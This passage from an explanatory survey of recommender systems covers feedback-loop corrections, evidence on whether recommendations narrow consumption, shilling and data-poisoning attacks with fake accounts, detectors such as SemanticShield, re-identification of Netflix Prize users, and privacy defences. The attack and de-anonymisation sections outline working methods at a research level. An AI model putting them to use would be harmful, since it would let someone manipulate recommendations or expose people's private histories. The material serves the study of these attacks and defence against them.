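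Weighting still fails if a service never recommends the same item to a person twice. Krauth and colleagues propose a correction called CAFL, which avoids this problem by using the person's response from when the item could still appear. It also reduces the weights of early observations as the record grows. CAFL assumes that people's tastes stay the same, and that recommending an item to someone doesn't affect other people's ratings, or that person's ratings of other items, in the same round. If tastes drift, the model has to include time.

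They tested CAFL on 3,000 simulated people and 1,000 items, with a recommender that made each of a person's top 100 items ten times as likely to appear as any other. After training on 20 ratings per person, they measured the error on randomly chosen items:

| Correction | RMSE |
|---|---|
| None | 1.41 |
| Weights based on item popularity | 1.41 |
| Best earlier correction for the loop | 1.38 |
| CAFL | 1.35 |

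Popularity weights barely helped, because an item's overall popularity doesn't show how likely the system was to offer it to a particular person. CAFL also reduced the similarity between people's recommendations in the MovieLens environment, where the feedback loop had increased it, but CAFL increased similarity in the environment based on Chaney and colleagues' work, as random data did. In most of the accuracy tests, the model that learned from random data did better than CAFL, so even a service that carefully logs its recommendation probabilities has a reason to keep a small random holdout.

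## Whether recommendations narrow what people watch, hear and buy

Simulations leave the question open, and evidence from real people is harder to get because those who rely on recommendations differ from those who don't. Someone who plays 200 songs a week hears more artists than someone who plays ten, and probably clicks on more recommendations too, so a simple comparison would suggest that recommendations widen taste. A comparison can also wrongly suggest that they narrow it, because a person who likes only Westerns is easy to please and may therefore use the recommender more than someone with varied tastes. To isolate the effect of recommendations, researchers need random assignment, as in an A/B test, or a *natural experiment*, in which an outside event such as a technical fault changes what some people see for reasons unrelated to their tastes.

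Even with random assignment, the result can depend on two choices. Researchers can measure individual or collective diversity, and the two can move in opposite directions, as they did in Fleder and Hosanagar's simulated market. Researchers must also choose what the control group sees, which could be no recommendations, a list of bestsellers or an older personalised list.

### Films on MovieLens

The best-known early study, *Exploring the Filter Bubble* (Nguyen, Hui and colleagues, 2014), used long rating histories from MovieLens, without random assignment. It compared people who took the site's recommendations with people who didn't, at the start and end of their histories. It used the tags that users attach to films to measure how similar the films on a list were. The recommended films became slightly more alike over time, but the range of films people watched narrowed less among those who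 followed recommendations, and they gave higher ratings.

The research group behind MovieLens announced its result under the title *Taking Recommendations Improves Consumption Diversity*, which overstates it. Users who followed recommendations still narrowed their viewing, but less than other users did. Users also chose whether to follow the recommendations, so the recommendations may not have caused the difference. Curious people may be more willing both to try a suggestion and to keep their viewing varied.

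A later experiment on the same site avoided comparing different people by randomising films instead. In *The Economics of Recommender Systems*, Aridor, Kluver and colleagues (2022) randomly divided the 750 films that the system ranked highest for each of more than 1,000 users into three sets with similar predicted ratings. For six months, the site recommended films from only one set. It also asked users what they expected of some films in that set and in a second set, which drew attention to the second set without recommending it. It did neither for the third set.

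| | Share of films that users watched |
|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.2% |
| Mentioned in a survey | 1.4% |
| Recommended | 3.0% |

In the study, recommendations reminded people that a film existed and also changed what they believed about it, mostly when they had been unsure. A revised version, *The Informational Role of Online Recommendations* (Aridor, Goncalves and colleagues, 2024), reports that this information had its strongest effect on less experienced users.

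The experiment suggests how people could narrow their own viewing, though it did not measure diversity. Users learned something about similar films by watching one, and they were more likely to watch films they felt sure about. If Ana enjoys *Alien*, another film about a monster on a spaceship becomes a safer choice than an unfamiliar romance, even if nobody recommends it. A recommender can still share responsibility for this narrowing, because it can start the process by recommending the first film.

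### An online shop with and without recommendations

The clearest comparison between recommendations and no recommendations comes from *How Do Recommender Systems Affect Sales Diversity?* (2017). Lee and Hosanagar analysed the records of 1,138,238 visitors to the Canadian website of one of North America's five largest retailers over two weeks in August 2013. About a tenth of the visitors saw a panel of products also viewed by people who had viewed the same item, another tenth saw a panel of products also bought by people who had bought the item, and the rest saw neither. Both panels used the item-based method of Sarwar and colleagues.

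Sales became more concentrated with both versions, especially the one based on purchases. With that version, the best-selling of the shop's several hundred narrow product categories took 5.6% of purchases, compared with 2.2% without recommendations. The share of the top five categories rose from 10.0% to 14.5%. Less popular products could lose market share but still sold more, because people bought more overall. Buyers who saw the purchase-based panel bought 2.56 items on average, compared with 2.44 for those who saw none.

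The effect on individuals is much less certain. Average individual diversity rose slightly, but most of the differences were too small to distinguish from chance. Only about 1.5% of visitors bought anything, and most buyers bought a single item, so two weeks of records could hardly show whether a person's shopping had become more varied.

Lee and Hosanagar also looked for evidence in the links between categories. Under the purchase-based version, the number of other categories that buyers in the best-selling category also bought from rose from 43 to 61. They concluded that recommendations lead people to explore, but steer similar people toward the same kinds of products. This is plausible, although a category that gains buyers will also gain links even if no individual buys from more categories.

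The test also largely leaves out the feedback loop. The recommenders learned from the whole website's records, and more than three quarters of the visitors in the test saw no recommendations. If a shop showed recommendations to everyone for years, its recommender would learn from much more behaviour that its own recommendations had caused.

### Podcasts and music

Spotify's podcast experiment gives the strongest evidence that personalisation narrows individual habits. *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (Holtz, Carterette and colleagues, 2020) studied 852,937 paying subscribers in 17 countries who had never played a podcast on the service. For two weeks in 2019, they all had a row called "Podcasts to Try" near the top of the app. For one group, a neural network chose the podcasts in the row based on each person's music listening and personal details. The others saw the ten podcasts most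 popular with people of their age, gender and country.

Personalisation raised the number of podcasts played per person by 29%. Holtz and colleagues measured the variety of each person's listening by its entropy across Spotify's 13 podcast categories, with higher entropy meaning more variety. Among people who played at least one podcast, average entropy was 11.5% lower in the personalised group. The mix of categories also differed more between people, and a measure of how far each listener's mix lay from the average rose by 6%.

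The result for individuals reverses when users who played nothing are included. Personalisation then raised average entropy by 21%, because more people started listening and a non-listener scores 0. Leaving out non-listeners creates a different problem, because personalisation attracted people who would otherwise have played no podcasts, and they played only about 1.5 each, which leaves little room for variety. Holtz and colleagues therefore used age, gender and length of membership to estimate the effect on people who would have listened anyway, and found a similar fall in entropy. However, those three facts are a weak basis for guessing who would have listened.

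The category labels may also affect the measured difference in diversity. Podcast makers choose their own labels, and Spotify's researchers split each play equally among them. A listener who plays one episode therefore gets an entropy of 1.39 if the show has four labels and 0 if it has one. If the popular podcasts had more labels, people who saw the popular list would appear to listen more widely after a single episode. Holtz and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell how much of the difference comes from this.

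The test also provides little evidence about a long-term loop. The row disappeared once a person had played or followed any podcast, so it directly influenced mostly the first choice. Personalisation did affect other parts of the app, where plays rose by 10% and entropy among listeners fell by 3%. After the experiment, the differences shrank quickly. In a later version of the paper, Holtz and colleagues conclude that people returned to their usual habits when the personalised recommendations stopped. The first few weeks support this, but the later data are weaker evidence because Spotify gave everybody the personalised row in late May.

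Longer records of music listening also link algorithmic recommendations to less varied listening, but they can't establish the cause. Holtz and colleagues describe a 2020 study by Anderson and others, also on Spotify, which found that people's listening was more varied when they chose for themselves than when an algorithm chose. People whose listening became more varied over time did so by moving away from algorithmic listening. They may have moved away because they already wanted more variety.

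An earlier study of music by Hosanagar and others (2014) had a more favourable result. According to Lee and Hosanagar's summary, it was a statistical analysis of existing records, and it found that recommendations increased both collective diversity and the overlap between what different people consumed. Both can happen at once, because people who buy more songs can spread their purchases over more of the catalogue and still have more songs in common. However, the recommender was content-based, so the study is weak evidence about collaborative filtering.

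### Better recommendations at Netflix

The largest recent test, reported in *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026), compared two personalised systems among 8,559,252 Netflix subscribers over 60 days from February to April 2025. One group kept the recommender as it was at the start, while the other received every improvement Netflix released during the test. These included new model designs, different weights for plays and thumbs ratings, and separate rankers for particular parts of the service. None was designed to promote less popular titles.

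To measure concentration, the researchers squared each title's share and added up the squares. The sum is 0.5 if two titles have half the plays each, and 0.1 if ten titles have equal shares. The improvements lowered this figure by 5.7% for recommendations and by 1.2% for plays. The most-watched 5% of titles lost share, mainly to other titles in the more-watched half of the catalogue. The less-watched half gained almost nothing. According to the researchers, better models can identify the audience for a moderately popular title from limited data, but the least-watched titles still provide too little.

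Viewing hours also rose by 0.37%, and the number of different titles watched per person by 1.2%. The number of titles that people watched for at least 30 minutes, or to the end if the title was shorter, rose by 1.3%. The share of plays that reached this point fell slightly, perhaps because people who start more titles also start some they like less.

Everyone on the research team worked for Netflix, which has an interest in the result, but the random assignment and the size of the test make the direction of these changes credible. The test can't show how personalisation compares with none, since both groups had it. It also counted titles rather than kinds of film, so Ana would count as more diverse if she watched two more science-fiction films.

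### What switching personalisation off might do

A company would lose money by turning off personalisation for a large group for a long time, so *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues, 2025) estimates the effect with a model. The model is based on the viewing of two million American Netflix members, with a catalogue of about 7,000 titles. It predicts what a person will watch on a given day from their history and the titles the service recommends. The researchers then replaced the recommendations and recalculated what members would watch.

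| Replacement for the 2025 system | Estimated change in engagement | Estimated effect on diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix factorisation | −4% | much lower |
| The same popular titles for everyone | −12% | much lower |
| Random titles | −16% | hardly any gain |

According to these estimates, a service that turned off personalisation and showed everybody the most popular titles would narrow its members' viewing. Random recommendations would remove the bias towards hits but add almost no diversity, probably because people ignore most of them.

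Zielnicki and colleagues checked the model with a randomised experiment that varied how much space some product categories got in different people's recommendations. The model's predictions of which titles people would switch to correlated at 0.86 with what they did. This is good support for predictions about modest changes, but removing personalisation altogether is a far larger change. Members might respond by searching more or by cancelling, and the experiment tested neither response.

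The model also separates the effect of recommendations from viewers' existing tastes. People to whom Netflix recommends a title are much more likely to watch it than the average person who doesn't see it recommended. About 51% of this gap comes from the system picking people who were already inclined to watch the title. Another 42% comes from recommendations having more effect on those people than on others, and the remaining 7% is the effect a recommendation would have on anyone.

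### The case for narrowing and the case for widening

The case that recommendations narrow consumption starts with the MovieLens experiment, which shows that they change what people watch. A system that aims only at engagement will use that influence to offer more of what has already worked. As expected, listening rose in Spotify's test and the number of categories per listener fell. Holtz and colleagues also cite a field experiment on online news by Claussen and others (2019), in which personalisation reduced the variety of what individuals read, even in parts of the website that were not personalised. *Algorithms vs. Peers* (Huang and Ji, 2025) reports a randomised experiment with over 2.1 million users of the Chinese messaging service WeChat. Sharing by friends exposed people to more novel content than the algorithm did, but people engaged more with the novel content the algorithm showed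 them.

The opposing argument is that people narrow their own consumption and recommendations slow this down. Nguyen and colleagues found the least narrowing among people who took recommendations, and the Netflix improvements led people to watch more titles. Taking recommendations away may also leave people's interests much as they were. In a field experiment with 555,800 customers of an online shop, reported in *How Recommendation Affects Customer Search* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2024), customers who received fewer recommendations in a category that interested them searched more in that category and used more specific words.

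Much of the conflict over collective diversity disappears once the comparison groups are set side by side:

| | Comparison group saw | Length | Individual diversity | Concentration across all items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online shop (Lee and Hosanagar) | No recommendations | 2 weeks | No clear change | Rose |
| Podcasts (Holtz and colleagues) | Popular podcasts | 2 weeks | Fewer categories among listeners | Fell |
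| Netflix (Aridor and colleagues) | Older personalised system | 60 days | More titles | Fell |

The fall in concentration for podcasts was to be expected, because the personalised row replaced a list of the most popular podcasts. The shop's simple 2013 method was compared with showing no recommendations, and it favoured products that already sold well. The quality of the algorithm also matters, since the Netflix gains came from models that recommended moderately popular titles more accurately. A shop using a basic item-based method is therefore likely to see its sales become more concentrated, though a better system might avoid this.

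The conflicting findings on individuals are harder to reconcile. The Spotify study counted categories and the Netflix study counted titles, so each could be right about its own service. Newcomers to podcasts also have no habits to fall back on, unlike long-standing Netflix members. The concern is that recommendations narrow people's choices over years of use, but no randomised test here lasted longer than six months. The MovieLens records cover a long enough period, but they can't separate the effect of recommendations from differences between people who follow them and people who don't. On present evidence, a large narrowing effect on individuals looks unlikely for films, and a moderate one is plausible for podcasts and news.

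### News and political video

Variety across products is a poor guide to variety of political opinion. Holtz and colleagues point out that a recommender could lead people to more obscure material that all has the same slant. Direct evidence on politics is mixed. Barlacchi and colleagues cite a large experiment by Guess and others (2023) that found no short-term effect on political attitudes, and a study by Ribeiro and others (2020) that found more exposure to extreme content along chains of recommendations. They also cite Levy (2021), who found that exposure to news through an algorithm could increase polarisation.

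The first two findings are compatible because exposure and attitudes are different outcomes. Following a chain of recommendations from one video to the next shows where the links lead, but not how many people would click on them or whether those who did would change their minds. Audits that use automated viewers have the same limit, since a program that always plays the next video has no preferences and doesn't lose interest. An experiment with real people can measure attitudes, but a few weeks may be too short for attitudes to change.

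### Giving people more variety, or control over it

A service can offer people a way out of narrow recommendations if they dislike them. Sun, Akella and colleagues (2023) first interviewed 17 active MovieLens users for *Interactive Content Diversity and User Exploration in Online Movie Recommenders*. Twelve of the 16 who answered the question had felt that the site's recommendations kept them in a narrow range. Of the ten who gave an opinion on this, six were neutral, since a short list of familiar films is useful when someone wants to choose quickly. Only one called it a bad experience, and that person had dealt with it by switching to another of the four algorithms MovieLens offers.

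Sun and colleagues tested two additions to the home page in a field experiment. One was a row of broader recommendations that still reflected the person's tastes. The other added a slider with five levels of diversity, which reset to the middle level at each login. They report that access to broader recommendations improved both engagement and satisfaction. How much control people had and how well they liked the interface were good predictors of their satisfaction. The participants were enthusiasts who had logged in at least 12 times in a year and rated more than 20 films, so a typical streaming customer might never use the slider.

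In *User Perception of Differences in Recommender Algorithms* (2014), Ekstrand, Harper and colleagues asked people to compare lists of films from different algorithms. People were more satisfied with more diverse lists but less satisfied when a list had more unfamiliar films. A service that wants to broaden its lists could therefore begin with well-known films from several genres and add a few obscure ones.

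Researchers have not settled whether extra variety makes companies more money. Anderson and others found that Spotify users with more varied listening were less likely to leave and more likely to become paying subscribers. Holtz and colleagues suggest that if variety causes this, a recommender that increases listening but makes it less varied could add little revenue in the long run, or even reduce it. But enthusiastic listeners may simply listen more widely and also be more loyal. To test whether variety is the cause, a service would have to give randomly chosen users more varied recommendations and track their cancellations for many months.

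## Fake ratings and leaked histories

Collaborative filtering learns from other people's records, which creates two problems that a better model of taste can't solve. Outsiders can submit false records to the service, and they can sometimes work out a person's private record from what the service publishes.

### How a few fake accounts change a prediction

Suppose two fake users copy all four of Ana's ratings and give *E.T.* 1 star. Each has a correlation of 1.0 with Ana and rates *E.T.* two stars below its own mean over the shared films. With Ben and Cleo as the other neighbours, the neighbourhood formula gives Ana a predicted rating of 3 + (1.6 + 0.9 − 2 − 2)/3.7, or 2.59 stars, instead of 4.47 without the fakes. Correcting for small overlaps doesn't help, because the fakes share as many films with Ana as Ben and Cleo do.

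Researchers call the use of fake ratings to manipulate recommendations *shilling* or *data poisoning*. A producer may do it to promote a product or demote a rival's, and a competing service may do it to make the recommendations so bad that customers stop trusting them. In *Shilling Recommender Systems for Fun and Profit* (2004), Lam and Riedl noted that Amazon had found abuse of its recommenders at least twice. Sony Pictures had also admitted in 2001 that it advertised films with quotations from nonexistent critics.

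The crudest fake profiles contain random ratings. More effective ones rate each item near its average or give best-sellers high ratings, so that they slightly resemble many people. Others imitate one group, such as fans of a genre, and the most convincing ones copy a real person's history.

Lam and Riedl tested the effect of fake ratings on about a million MovieLens ratings from 7,463 people. They added 100 fake users, who imitated average opinion and gave top marks to 22 chosen films. With a user-based method, this raised the predicted ratings of those films by 1.30 stars on average, and even 25 fake users raised them by 1.03. With an item-based method, 100 fake users raised them by only 0.47. User-based lists of 40 recommended films contained 0.57 chosen films on average before the attack and about 11 afterwards. Item-based lists still contained fewer than one on average.

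Item-based methods resist fake ratings better than user-based methods because fake accounts can't change the many real ratings behind most film similarities. This protection disappears when an item has few raters. In the small table, the same two fake accounts lower Ana's item-based prediction from 4.15 to 1.95, a bigger drop than in her user-based prediction.

Attackers can also get around item-based filtering's resistance to fake ratings by targeting one audience. In 2005, Mobasher, Burke and colleagues confirmed in *Effective Attack Models for Shilling Item-Based Collaborative Filtering Systems* that general attacks had little effect on an item-based method. They then aimed fake profiles at people who had liked at least three of five horror films, including *Alien*. The promoted film rose much more for these fans than for users in general. Such fans are also the most likely buyers, so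 the attacker loses little by reaching only them.

The measured effect of fake ratings on matrix factorisation ranges from slight to severe. *Sharpness-Aware Poisoning* (2026) used a million MovieLens ratings and fakes equal to about 1% of users. The promoted films appeared in 2.9% of top-20 lists before the attacks and 3.0 to 4.3% afterwards. *Towards Adversarially Robust Recommendation from Adaptive Fraudster Detection* (2022) reports far larger effects on Yelp reviews. With 1% fakes, one attack raised the promoted items' share of top-10 lists from 21% to 30%, and another raised it to 70%.

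An attack's effectiveness depends heavily on what the attacker knows. In *Data Poisoning Attacks on Factorization-Based Collaborative Filtering*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2016) assumed complete knowledge of the model to find the worst case. *Spattack* (2025) argues that earlier attacks often needed access to most or all of the rating matrix, which outsiders rarely have. Copying the ratings of a few public reviewers doesn't require this access, but it gives the attacker less control.

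### Detecting fake accounts

A service can't rely on its usual accuracy scores to reveal an attack. Lam and Riedl's attacks affected so few films that none raised the average error by more than 0.023 stars. In *The Role of Fake Users in Sequential Recommender Systems*, Betello (2024) found that the accuracy score NDCG stayed fairly stable when fake users were added to the data, while a measure of how closely people's lists matched their earlier ones often fell almost to zero. Tracking how much the lists change between training runs is therefore a better way to detect an attack, although new releases change them too.

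Older detectors look for statistical oddities, such as ratings far from everyone else's or accounts that resemble each other more than real people do. *SemanticShield* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) also checks what the items are. Two lightweight filters first pick out accounts that closely resemble another account or concentrate on obscure items. A language model then uses the titles and descriptions in each flagged account's history to assess whether a real person would plausibly have chosen those items. The researchers trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for this, and it did better than a 70-billion-parameter model that had not been trained for the task.

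They tested six kinds of attack. Converted into numbers of accounts, their average results on MovieLens data, with 6,040 real users and 60 fakes, are as follows:

| Detector | Fakes caught | Real users wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical filter (PCA-VarSelect) | 13 | 1,014 |
| Graph clustering (GAGE) | 24 | 1,502 |
| Spreading suspicion between linked accounts (CBS) | 57 | 96 |
| Untrained 70-billion-parameter language model | 56 | 43 |
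| SemanticShield | 60 | 4 |

Avoiding false alarms matters as much as catching fakes, because real users far outnumber fake ones. If a service deleted every account that the statistical filter flagged, about 99% of the deleted accounts would belong to real people. SemanticShield also caught 97 to 100% of the fakes in two attacks that were not in its training data. But none of these attacks was designed to fool a language model, and the model checks only the accounts that the earlier filters flag.

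Attackers who adapt are much harder to catch. *An Efficient and Effective Agentic Group Shilling Attack on Recommender Systems* (2026) tested five detectors, including GAGE but not SemanticShield, against a group of fake accounts run by language models that adjusted their behaviour when the service seemed to be reacting. The detectors had caught 57 to 92% of the fakes in three earlier attacks but caught only 26 to 35% of this group, and about two thirds of the accounts they flagged belonged to real people. They classified at most 40% of all accounts correctly, which is worse than a coin toss, so they were probably relying on the wrong signs. Retraining them on attacks of this kind might help.

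Detection has a more basic limit when fake profiles copy the histories of real users. *Auditing Representation-Space Fraud Detection* (2026) confirms that such profiles are a known weak point of detectors that expect artificial patterns. For example, a similarity filter would flag Ana's imitators, but it would also flag Ana, and a language model would rate all three histories equally plausible.

Some automated accounts distort the data without intent to deceive. *Do Recommendation Algorithms Work When Users Are LLM Agents?* (2026) warns that AI agents may not have stable tastes, so a recommender that learns from their activity may serve people less well. It suggests detecting such accounts and leaving them out of training and testing.

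### Identity checks and robust models

A service can also make attacks with fake accounts harder or more expensive. Lam and Riedl suggested puzzles that are hard for software, and Mobasher and colleagues mentioned limits on how fast a new account can add ratings. Suppose a service has a million customers and an attacker needs fake accounts equal to 1% of them, or 10,000. The attack costs $10,000 if each account needs its own $1 phone number, and $100,000 if each needs a $10 subscription. Puzzles give less protection now that software can solve many of them. No identity check stops real customers from selling their opinions, and checks that require personal details create a privacy risk.

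New and obscure items need extra protection because a few fake raters can outnumber the real ones. Lam and Riedl found that, under user-based filtering, an attack increased a film's recommendations more when the film had fewer ratings. They advised services to start new items with ratings from critics, trusted volunteers or programs that rate by content. A long-standing MovieLens user was convinced that people were promoting new films with fake ratings, but the researchers searched the ratings and found no evidence.

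Robust models are designed to limit the harm from fakes that get through. One approach gives suspicious-looking accounts less weight during training. In the Yelp test, this cut the promoted items' share of top-10 lists under the stronger attack from 70% to 31%, still well above the 21% without an attack. Another approach, *adversarial training*, makes small harmful changes to the model's parameters or data during training to teach it to withstand them. *Understanding and Improving Adversarial Collaborative Filtering for Robust Recommendation* (2024) proves that under certain conditions this lowers the error compared with ordinary training.

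Defences have made modest gains against recent attacks. In *Sharpness-Aware Poisoning*, one defence that removes suspicious users and two forms of adversarial training each reduced the promoted films' share of top-10 lists by less than a fifth. That share includes recommendations the films would have received without the attack. If the attack had added about a third of the share, as the strongest one did for top-20 lists, a cut of a fifth would remove more than half of the attacker's gain.

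*PORE* (2023) combines the votes of many recommenders, each trained on a random part of the data. It proves that a certain number of a user's recommendations will survive any attack that uses up to a set number of fake accounts. Suppose each recommender trains on a random 1% of 50,000 users. With ten fake accounts, about 90% of the recommenders train on none of them, so the vote hardly changes. Many attack studies assume fakes equal to 1% of users, which here means 500. At that level, more than 99% of the recommenders train on at least one fake, and the guarantee is useless. Training on so few users also makes each recommender less accurate.

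### Identifying people in the Netflix data

Before Netflix released the data for its prediction contest, it replaced customers' names with numbers. It told contestants that the ratings could not identify anyone reliably, because it had published only a sample and altered some of the data. Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008), in *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets*, showed that this was wrong. Their program starts with a few films that someone is known to have rated and searches for that person's record:

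1. It gives each record in the data points for every known film with a similar rating and date.
2. It gives more points for rarely rated films. A film with 100 raters counts 2.5 times as much as one with 100,000.
3. It names the record with the most points only if its lead over the runner-up is large compared with the spread of all the scores. Otherwise it reports no match.

| What the outsider knows | Subscribers identified |
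|---|---|
| 8 ratings, 2 of them possibly wrong, with dates to within 14 days | 99% |
| 2 ratings, with dates to within 3 days | 68% |
| 6 correct ratings out of 8, for films outside the 500 most rated, without dates | 84% |

The method works because the data are sparse. For most subscribers, no other record was half similar to theirs by the researchers' measure, so a few films are enough to distinguish a person. Netflix's precautions made little difference. The researchers compared two acquaintances' ratings on the Netflix website with their published records and found that only 1 of 306 ratings differed for one and 5 of 229 for the other. To test the effect of publishing only a sample, they removed a person's record and ran the search again, and the program usually detected that the record was missing.

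They then tested the method on a few dozen public profiles from the Internet Movie Database (IMDb) and found two very strong matches. One person's Netflix record revealed strong opinions on political films and hints about his religion that were absent from his public ratings. They kept the sample small to respect IMDb's terms of use, so the test doesn't show how many subscribers were at risk. But an outsider wouldn't need IMDb, since a chat with a colleague about films could supply enough ratings to find that colleague's record.

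*Netflix Prize*, the University of Edinburgh's lecture notes, records that some of those affected sued. Four customers filed suit in December 2009, claiming that the release had broken a federal law on video rental privacy. Netflix settled the case in March 2010 and cancelled its second contest, which would have included customers' ages and postcodes. The lecture notes describe a similar mistake in 2016, when Australia's Department of Health published medical billing records of about 2.9 million people and outsiders could identify some of them.

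### Inferring purchases from public lists

A shop can leak purchases without publishing any customer's record. Calandrino, Kilzer and colleagues (2011) showed this in *"You Might Also Like:"*, using the lists of related items on shopping and media sites. Suppose Ana has publicly reviewed five obscure books, and a book about an illness then moves up the "people also bought" lists of all five in the same week. Most likely, one person who owns all five bought it, and that person is probably Ana.

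Under Amazon's cosine formula, obscure items leak the most because a single purchase changes their similarity scores more. If one of Ana's books has 20 buyers, the book about the illness has 30, and one person has bought both, the books' similarity is 1/√(20 × 30), or about 0.04. When Ana buys the book about the illness, the similarity doubles to about 0.08. For two best-sellers with 10,000 buyers each and 1,000 in common, one more shared buyer raises the similarity only from 0.1000 to 0.1001.

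Calandrino and colleagues tested such inferences on data from Amazon, Last.fm, the book site LibraryThing and the recommendation site Hunch. They also described an active version, in which an attacker who knows some of Ana's choices creates several fake accounts that copy them. In a user-based system, each fake account's nearest neighbours are then the other fakes and Ana, so any new item the system recommends to it probably comes from her history.

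### What protection costs

*Differential privacy* is a formal guarantee that adding or removing one person's record changes the probability of any published result by a factor of at most e^ε. This limits what the result can reveal about that person. A smaller ε gives stronger protection. At ε = 0.1 the factor is about 1.11, so the result reveals almost nothing about whether a particular person is in the data, but at ε = 5 it is about 148. Unlike removing names, differential privacy protects people regardless of what else an outsider knows.

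A service provides differential privacy by adding random noise. Suppose a shop wants to publish how many people bought each pair of products, and counts at most 20 products per customer. Each customer then affects up to 190 pairs, and in the simplest scheme the noise on each count averages 190/ε in size. With ε at 1, the noise barely changes a count of 50,000 but hides a count of 50. Accuracy therefore drops most for little-known items and for people with unusual tastes, who already get worse recommendations because of popularity bias.

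Recommendations lose less accuracy if the service publishes only a trained model and uses each person's own history, without noise, to make recommendations for that person. In *Differentially Private Recommender Systems*, McSherry and Mironov (2009) adapted several of the contestants' methods to the Netflix data in this way, and the adapted methods still beat Netflix's Cinematch.

Another protection, called *federated learning*, is to keep histories on people's devices. The service sends the film factors to each phone, the phone calculates changes to them from its owner's ratings, and the service adds up the changes from all the phones. In principle this loses no accuracy, because the total is the same as if the service had held all the ratings. But it requires a lot of data traffic. With 200 factors for each of Netflix's 17,770 films, a phone would download about 14 megabytes at every step,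 and with a million products it would download 800 megabytes. Using fewer steps or fewer phones reduces the traffic but can make the model less accurate.

The changes a phone sends back can reveal what its owner watched, because only the factors of films the owner rated change much. To prevent this, the service needs either encryption that lets it see only the total across phones, or added noise, which again reduces accuracy.

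Hiding histories also makes fake accounts harder to find, because SemanticShield and similar detectors need to read those histories. *Spattack* shows that attackers can poison federated recommenders too. Differential privacy limits the influence of any single account, but the limit weakens quickly as more accounts work together. With ε at 0.1, two fake accounts can change the probability of a result by a factor of at most 1.22, but for 50 the limit is 148.
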